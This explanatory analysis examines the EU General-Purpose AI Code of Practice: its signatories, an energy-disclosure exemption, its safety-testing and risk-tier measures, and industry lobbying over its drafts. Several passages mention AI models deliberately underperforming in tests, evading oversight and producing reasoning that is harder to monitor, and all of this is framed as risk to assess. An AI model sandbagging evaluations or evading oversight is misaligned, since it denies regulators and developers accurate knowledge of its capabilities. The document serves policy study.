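In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. Eight are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The European signatories include Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias from France; Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany; Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy; and Dweve from the Netherlands. The other four are AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo, Cohere from Canada and Bria AI from Israel.

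An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from April 2026, listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight little-known firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer on the list, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the departures. Some of these firms may not have been providers of GPAI models, in which case they had no duties for the Code to help them meet. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach. It matters much more that most of the leading Western developers are on the list and that the large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not.

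xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The Commission accepted the partial signature. xAI can rely on the Code for its duties under Article 55, but must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. Companies can thus choose the chapters that suit them, although every provider has to comply with the whole of Article 53 whatever it signs.

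Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

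Kaplan's complaint about scope is worth taking seriously because CCIA Europe made the same one and a code is supposed to explain existing duties, not add to them. But making general words such as "state of the art" concrete requires writing down things that the Act does not mention. Whether a measure explains a duty or extends it has to be argued case by case, and Kaplan's short statement did not identify any measures. His point about uncertainty is weaker because Meta, by declining to sign, gave up the more predictable form of supervision and kept a duty whose content is much less certain.

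### The energy exemption

While Meta was objecting that the Code went beyond the Act, a member of the European Parliament was objecting that it required less than the Act on energy consumption. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document their models' "known or estimated" energy consumption, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. If a provider does not know the figure, it can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

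The Code includes a form for this documentation, with entries for the energy used in training and, where applicable, in running the model. According to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes less wasteful software, a provider may claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". A company that rents its chips could easily lack this information, because the data centre's owner measures the electricity and may not share the readings.

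The Act's fallback seems to be meant for exactly this situation. A rough estimate needs only three quantities:

energy ≈ chip-hours × average power per chip × data-centre overhead

Suppose a provider has rented 200,000 chip-hours but doesn't know how much power the chips drew. The manufacturer gives a maximum of 700 watts per chip, and 400 watts is a cautious guess at the low end. Cooling and other equipment might add between 10% and 50%. The estimate therefore runs from 200,000 × 0.4 × 1.1 = 88,000 kilowatt-hours to 200,000 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 210,000 kilowatt-hours. This range is wide, with the high figure about 2.4 times the low one, but it is still an estimate. The provider will usually know its chip-hours from the rental invoice, and it needs similar information anyway to check whether its model is above the compute thresholds.

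Some cases may be harder, for instance if a cloud company runs the model on chips of its own design and discloses neither their number nor their power. The text of the Act allows for unknown figures but not for omitted ones, so a narrow exemption for these cases would be harder to reconcile with it, though easy to defend as common sense.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reported on 29 July 2025 that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, wanted the Commission to correct the exemption in the adequacy assessment. The Code passed three days later with the exemption in place. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure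 application* (2025) summarises his argument that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission had told Lagodinsky it saw its role as limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and would not amend the text to align it with the Act. Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy, and to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual elements and how it would decide whether to grant the Code general validity.

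The Commission's position has some merit. If it could rewrite individual measures after the experts had finished, the Code would in effect be the Commission's own text, and companies that had signed one version might be committed to another. Article 56 also refers to assessing whether a code covers the duties, which can be read as one judgement on the code as a whole.

But the Commission could have found the Code adequate except on energy, and told providers to follow the Act there, instead of rewriting the Code or approving all of it. EU law already allows something similar for harmonised standards. The Commission can publish a reference to a standard with a restriction, so that the presumption of conformity does not cover a defective part. The AI Office can also encourage a review of the Code. An all-or-nothing assessment lets through any departure from the Act that is too small to justify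 rejecting 40 measures, and drafters or companies who know this can expect small exemptions to survive.

Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. This made sense only together with the correction, because giving the uncorrected text general validity could have extended the exemption to companies that had never signed. The July 2026 amendment removed the option of an implementing act while the inquiry was still open.

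Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that she encouraged the Commission to achieve the Act's aims on energy data. The Commission can ignore this, since even an Ombudsman's formal recommendations are not binding. But it has begun to work on measurement. Digital Watch describes a Commission-funded study meant to produce a framework for measuring AI's energy use and perhaps an energy label. The Commission said in that context that a full picture requires data on computing resources, electricity and hardware, some of which the exemption lets providers leave out.

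A signatory that has used the exemption is still bound by the duty in Annex XI, because a voluntary code cannot repeal part of a law. A court could hold that the missing figure breaches the Act, but the practical risk is small. Someone would first have to bring the case, and the Commission, which is the only enforcer, has said it will mainly check whether signatories adhere to the Code, as this one has. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the missing figure, because the provider gives the completed form to the authorities on request and need not publish it.

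## What the Code makes concrete and what it leaves to the companies

Of the Code's 40 measures, 32 are in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) groups these 32 under ten commitments and ties the commitments to the duties in Article 55. A few measures require a specific result. For example, a company must encrypt its unreleased model parameters with at least 256-bit security, and an official can check whether it has. Many more require a procedure. A company has to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but no measure limits how high the estimate may be. Companies make other decisions themselves, including the most important one, how much risk to accept.

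If a rule requires a specific result, a company breaches it by missing that result. When the rule requires a procedure instead, the company breaches it only by skipping a step or doing one badly, and people can argue for a long time about what counts as badly.

### From a framework to a list of risks

The compliance officer with a model due for release in two months would start with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how her company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. It must set out when the company runs quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each risk level requires, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the risk level of its current ones. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted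 copy within five business days of approval. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year.

The Code sets the headings and the dates, and each company writes the content. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published a template based mainly on this chapter, with sample wording and blank sections for companies to fill in.

The Code is firmer about which risks a company must look at. Every signatory has to assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For everything else, the officer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. Then she decides which of them are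 systemic. She therefore has to consider bias in the hiring tools that other firms build on the model, but she may drop it if she concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. That conclusion would be easy to defend, since much weaker models can discriminate too.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code and is also used to comply with a Californian law. It describes a "holistic" process for identifying systemic risks, which produces the four risks that the Code makes compulsory and no others. OpenAI defines systemic risk to include a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, though the Code contains no such figures.

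### How much testing is enough

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code turns this into a series of steps. For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a label such as "moderate".

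The Code requires tests to be at least state of the art, which its glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best, so a provider cannot meet the requirement for tests just by copying its competitors' accepted methods. But risk levels, safeguards and safety margins only have to be "appropriate", and best practice can be enough for that. On these points the companies could in effect set the standard for one another, although a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art.

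Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. They must at least match what relevant attackers could do. If criminals would connect the model to hacking software, for example, typing a few questions into a chat window does not adequately test its cyberattack capability. Testers also have to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The officer did not know whether a week of adversarial testing was enough. As a rough guide, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

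### What common benchmarks miss

She might hope to save time with public benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers already use to compare their models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much these reveal about the risks in the Code. They used six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total: five from the public reports of leading developers and a newer test written by experts. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions on 57 subjects and made up 59% of the total.

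The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, using a list slightly shorter than the one in the final Code. To check the labels, human experts annotated 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which of the four risks, so the researchers assigned them.

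| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

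The shares in the third column overstate coverage. Nearly all the questions counted under manipulation test whether a model invents facts or shows social bias, and a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question often counted as an invented fact. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. The very small numbers are uncertain because about a fifth of the model's capability labels were wrong by the experts' standard. But even 60 cyberattack questions, instead of the 31 counted, would be far too few for a serious assessment.

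A high score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of compliance. The study's six benchmarks did not include specialised tests such as SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using, so it does not show that companies leave the dangerous capabilities untested. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which people look for behaviour nobody predicted, and a fixed set of questions cannot replace that.

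### When outsiders have to test the model

The officer's own colleagues can do part of the testing, but independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, and secure systems for handling information. They must not depend on the company financially or operationally, which could be difficult for a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer. The AI Office held a workshop on these qualifications, which are the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

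A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paraphrases this as "reasonable efforts", a common legal phrase for a duty to try but not to succeed. A company whose search fails can still release its model, but it must explain the failure to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The officer has little time to spare, because a 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes 40 of the roughly 43 business days in two months.

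The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. It makes sense for a cheaper version of a model the company has already assessed. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on short, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-relevant ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied have only about 31 questions on cyberattack capability, so the officer would need better benchmarks to compare two models' capability there.

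A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve without it if the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some models could therefore be exempted from outside testing on the basis of an earlier model that no outsider ever tested. A company might also try to use each exempt model as the reference for a slightly stronger successor. On the better reading of the Code, an exempt model can't be used this way because it hasn't completed every part of the assessment, but the Code doesn't say this directly.

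Unless the model is similarly safe, the company must continue external testing after release by giving a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions are unusually precise and could be important to researchers who want to publish unfavorable findings.

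### One company's tiers for cyberattacks

After testing its model, the company has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires it to define "tiers", or levels of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It chooses how many tiers there are, where each begins and how much risk it will tolerate.

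OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks. In Tier 1, the model adds little to public resources or helps with known methods of attack. In Tier 2, it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. In Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but does not specify in its public summary how many systems count as many or how well a target must be defended. If a model's test scores reach levels that the company fixed in advance, the model may have entered a new tier, and the company then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

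Suppose the officer's company wants something more exact. It builds 40 simulated attacks and writes in its framework that a model enters Tier 2 when it completes at least half of them without help. The company argues that a model below that threshold fails too often to be of much use to a small criminal group. It releases Tier 2 models only to customers it has vetted, and less capable models to everyone.

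The new model completes 17 attacks, fails at 17 and refuses to attempt the other six. Its score is 42.5% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the company leaves them out and 57.5% if they count as successes. The 42.5% figure would be hard to defend, because the Code requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating a model and mentions refusals as a possible cause of low scores. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), OpenAI made the most cautious choice for GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes. She finds this defensible, but objects that OpenAI presented it as a technical detail when it was a decision about which kind of mistake to prefer.

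A better test would use a version of the model without refusal training. Suppose this version completes 18 of the 40 attacks, or 45%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%, so the true success rate could easily be above half. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't specify its size. If the company chooses a margin of two percentage points, its effective threshold is 48% and everyone gets the model. With a margin of ten points, the threshold falls to 40% and only vetted customers get it.

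### Safeguards and security

If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. The Code lists eight kinds of safeguard, such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse and limiting access at first. None is compulsory, but the company has to choose "appropriate" ones that are robust enough against attempts to remove or get around them. A company that lets the public download its model must take that into account when choosing, since anyone with the parameters can retrain the model and use it without the company's permission.

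The cybersecurity measures are much more specific. A company must protect its unreleased models at least against insiders and against a group of outside criminals, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good existing tools, but no access to the company at the start. It must plan for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. The protections include a register of every stored copy of the parameters, background checks on staff and, at least every six months, a review of who has access. A company can replace most of these protections with others that achieve the same purpose, so the Code leaves the method partly open. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code's demands on misuse and cybersecurity as extensive, but find that the Act itself contains relatively little on misuse.

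A model is exempt from all the security measures if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it covers more models whenever someone releases a stronger one for download.

### What an inspector can hold a company to

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and under what conditions the reasoning would no longer hold. It must also contain all relevant test results, the scoring methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business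 days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The Code does not give the AI Office the right to approve a model before release, so its inspectors will usually study the evidence when people are already using the model.

An inspector who reads the officer's report might think that completing half of the simulated attacks is far too high a threshold, but the Code sets no threshold to compare it with. Measure 4.1 requires a justification, and she could call the company's weak. However, a competitor could set its own threshold at 80% and defend it with an argument of similar quality. To insist on a lower threshold, the inspector would have to show under Article 55 that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

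Her position is much stronger if the company departs from its own framework, because Measure 1.2 states that "Signatories will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". If the model had scored 55% and the company had released it to everyone, she could quote this sentence beside the company's promise to restrict such models to vetted customers. The company could have raised its threshold to 60% beforehand, but it would have had to record how and why it did so and send the revised framework to the AI Office.

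This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. The requirement that tiers be measurable counteracts this. An inspector could, for instance, ask OpenAI for the score levels it set in advance and its reasons for any "holistic judgment" that departed from them.

Martino Lena also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, yet released the model and treated its alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. The Code addresses this only through reporting. It lists reasoning that is less legible to humans as an example of what belongs in a Model Report, but sets no minimum level of legibility. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of where providers make such judgements, and that providers explain each decision under the same headings. Inspectors could then notice if one company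 was consistently more lenient than the rest. Providers would still decide how much risk to accept, and might all be too lenient in the same way.

The chapter relies heavily on the justifications companies give in their reports, so it needs skilled officials to challenge them. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. The chapter would work badly if the number of reports grew much faster than the staff.

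The Code also requires companies to make particular people responsible for systemic risks. A company is presumed to have done so if it follows a listed structure in which, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. This measure is fairly detailed, but it still left enough doubt that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how companies should interpret it.

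### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code replaces the phrase with numbers.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
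| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company plans to do, while the analysis of causes can come later. The company has more time to report a death than a security breach, presumably because a breach may still be spreading.

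These deadlines are fixed except in "exceptional circumstances", but it can be hard to tell when they start to run. The period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Suppose a newspaper reports a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot but does not name the chatbot's maker. A company that never looked into the story could claim that it had no suspicion. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, though it does not specify how thoroughly.

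### Model documentation and copyright

The Code's other two chapters are much shorter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter is mainly a standard form on which a provider records a model's licence, technical details, uses and data. An official can see at once whether an entry is blank, so the form leaves little to dispute apart from exemptions such as the one for energy data.

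The copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into five measures. A signatory adopts and applies such a policy. It collects only web material that it can lawfully access, and it respects machine-readable refusals such as those in robots.txt, a file where a website's owner states what automated programs may collect. It also takes proportionate technical steps to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and gives rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

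The commitment to obey robots.txt is fairly clear, and a website's owner can sometimes check compliance in the site's own records. The measure on outputs is more like a duty to make reasonable efforts. If a model reproduces a song's lyrics, the company has not necessarily broken its commitment, because it promised only to take suitable precautions. To show a breach, a rightsholder would need to know which precautions the company took and what others would have cost, and the company has most of that information.

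### New demands or existing practice?

Part of the Code writes down what leading companies already did, and that part would change little for those that sign. OpenAI says its approach draws on industry best practice and on METR's earlier proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, in which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. When OpenAI (2026) published its framework for the Code, it wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applied the relevant parts to legal requirements. At least some of the companies that signed were therefore already familiar with the idea of capability tiers with matching safeguards.

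In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared parts of the Code with the public practice of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that at least one developer already varied the computing time available to its model in tests of cyberattack and CBRN capabilities, as the Code recommends. Existing practice was weaker on internal control. Under the Code, large companies should have someone, such as a head of internal audit, check whether their risk management is adequate. According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), two of the eight developers had frameworks that mentioned no internal or external audit function, and three had no public safety framework.

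Harmful manipulation is probably the best example of the Code requiring more than a company was ready to do. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for this risk, as it does for the other three compulsory risks, and Commitment 3 requires model evaluations. In its public summary, OpenAI describes no such tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. OpenAI could be right, since influence campaigns depend on what many users do over time. But under the Code, monitoring supplements testing and cannot replace it. Unless the unredacted framework that OpenAI owes the AI Office contains more, an inspector could cite both provisions against the company.

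## What changed between the drafts of the Code and who had asked for it

The first two drafts of the Code required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text lets each company decide whether to treat it as one. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for this requirement to become optional, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl published in April 2025. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout the drafting and got a much weaker Code as a result.

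They relied on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of whom were anonymous. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their account is worth checking against the drafts, which support some of their claims and complicate others.

### Access to the drafters

The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations, but about 350 of them had no access to the workshops where model providers met the chairs. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the other participants never received the minutes of these workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

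Before the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through an online platform and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. According to the investigation, participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said they could only react with emojis. Participants could apply for speaking slots, but the deadline sometimes passed before the document under discussion had come out.

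Voting on questions should have favoured the groups with the most participants, provided they could coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), is consistent with this order. In it, the Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states, and added that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to further workshops. Kroet reports that the Commission later denied that technology companies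 had more access than others. This denial is hard to accept for meetings with the chairs, although all participants could send written comments.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right that developers were outnumbered, since the thirty or so companies on the workshop list made up about 8% of the organisations. But participants had no vote on the text, so their numbers mattered less than having time with the drafters and enough staff to prepare detailed comments. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process.

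The drafters had a good reason to meet providers separately, since they needed to learn from them which measures would work. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Neither point explains why the other participants could not read the minutes, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

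### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The Commission had hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while already working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. The corporate members of CEPS include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

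How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders described mainly organisational work, such as preparing meetings and collecting questions, but said that the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments. Participants sent 354 submissions on the first draft, and the second draft came out three weeks after the deadline for comments. To read them all, the chairs would have had to get through about 17 a day while rewriting the text. If the chairs relied on summaries, whoever wrote them helped decide which objections the chairs noticed. Nobody has produced evidence that the consultants slanted any summaries.

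EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that commercial ties do not automatically amount to such a conflict, though they may be politically problematic. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two contractors and the Commission did not reply before publication.

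The two campaign groups said they would complain to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports their claim that the Commission had left their follow-up questions unanswered. They could cite a precedent from November 2020, when the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, criticised the Commission for hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should treat environmental and social factors. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that O'Reilly found too few safeguards against legitimate doubts. The groups' case looks weaker, however, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas the consultants on the Code supported independent authors.

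The complaint accusing the consultants of a conflict of interest has no known outcome. In spring 2026 the current Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and the gap between the Act and the Code on matters such as energy data. None concerned the consultants, so Anjinho may have declined to open an inquiry into the complaint or closed one earlier.

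### Four provisions in four versions

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts before the final text: *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The table shows four provisions as they appeared in each draft.

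| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Who had asked for a change, and with what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six compulsory risks | One of five compulsory risks | Optional | A company must consider it but may find that it is not systemic | Google and Microsoft wanted it optional; it stayed off the compulsory list |
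| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable" due diligence before a contract | Due diligence, assurances from the supplier and, failing those, sample checks | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure | Google and Microsoft objected to the checks; the final text dropped them |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required in specified cases, unless the company finds no qualified assessor | Normally required, for risks the provider has identified | Normally required, with two exemptions | Providers opposed strict mandates, others wanted them; the duty survived with exemptions |
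| Public transparency about safety | Publish the framework and model reports, with redactions | Separate commitment kept | Publish what is needed to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish summaries, under a similar condition | No known request behind the change |

### Discrimination and the definition of systemic risk

The first draft of the Code had two groups of risks. It listed six that companies had to treat as systemic and mentioned others, such as privacy infringements, that they "may" identify. The second draft was stricter and required companies to consider those other risks. Corporate Europe Observatory mistakenly writes that the second draft introduced the split between compulsory and optional risks, which it says then gave companies something to lobby about.

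The drafters received opposite requests on discrimination. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted a broader description of the risk. It called the qualifier "large-scale" unnecessary and cited evidence of serious bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). Google and Microsoft wanted to move the risk to the optional list, and the drafters did so in the third draft.

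There was also a legal reason for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also discriminate. The second draft made this link to advanced capabilities the first consideration for choosing risks, yet it attributed discrimination to "propensities", a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Discrimination therefore already fit the drafters' criteria poorly almost three months before they moved it.

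Critics of the change recognised this reasoning. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the new list to a narrow interpretation of the Act that requires a causal link between advanced capabilities and a risk. CDT objects that a recital of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a Tech Policy Press essay against the third draft, describes the drafters' apparent argument similarly.

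The recital gives some support to the broader reading, but recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its definitions. The drafters could have defended either list. They may have chosen the narrow one because of the companies' lobbying, their own legal analysis or both, since lobbyists can persuade people with a good legal argument.

The AI Office had its own reason for caution, since a short list of risks was less likely to conflict with whatever it later decided. In a note inserted into the second draft, it wrote that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines.

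### Checks on other people's datasets

A company that buys or downloads a dataset may not know whether whoever compiled it respected copyright. The first draft required companies to carry out "reasonable" due diligence before signing a contract with a supplier and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with rightsholders' refusals.

The second draft was much more demanding. A company had to seek assurances about the data's copyright status, lawful access to it and compliance with the legal exceptions, and then examine whether those assurances were plausible. If it lacked sufficient assurances, as it often would for a dataset anyone can download, it had to assess the dataset from its description and random samples. The company only had to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to do all this, and it did not have to check every work.

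Google and Microsoft complained in their papers that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The complaint had some basis, because companies would have had to document their checks, but keeping records for a regulator is different from having to prove innocence in court. Under the third draft, companies only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The final text has no separate measure on third-party datasets, though the general duty to have a copyright policy still covers them.

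This retreat looks large when the third draft is compared with the second, but the third was fairly close to the first, which had also centred on requests for information. The final text is weaker than all three drafts.

One of Corporate Europe Observatory's comparisons is misleading. It contrasts a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" in the second draft with reasonable efforts against infringing output in the third. The prohibition was a clause that providers had to put in their terms for users. The second draft's closer counterpart was a promise to make "best efforts" to stop a model from memorising protected works so thoroughly that it reproduces them. Moving from best efforts to reasonable efforts was still a concession, but a smaller one than the comparison suggests.

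Companies apparently pushed hardest on copyright. A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called the copyright chapter "make or break" in a paper. Authors often cannot find out whether a company trained a model on their books. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without a list of individual works, they can neither complain nor check whether a company respected their refusal.

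### Where the companies did not get their way

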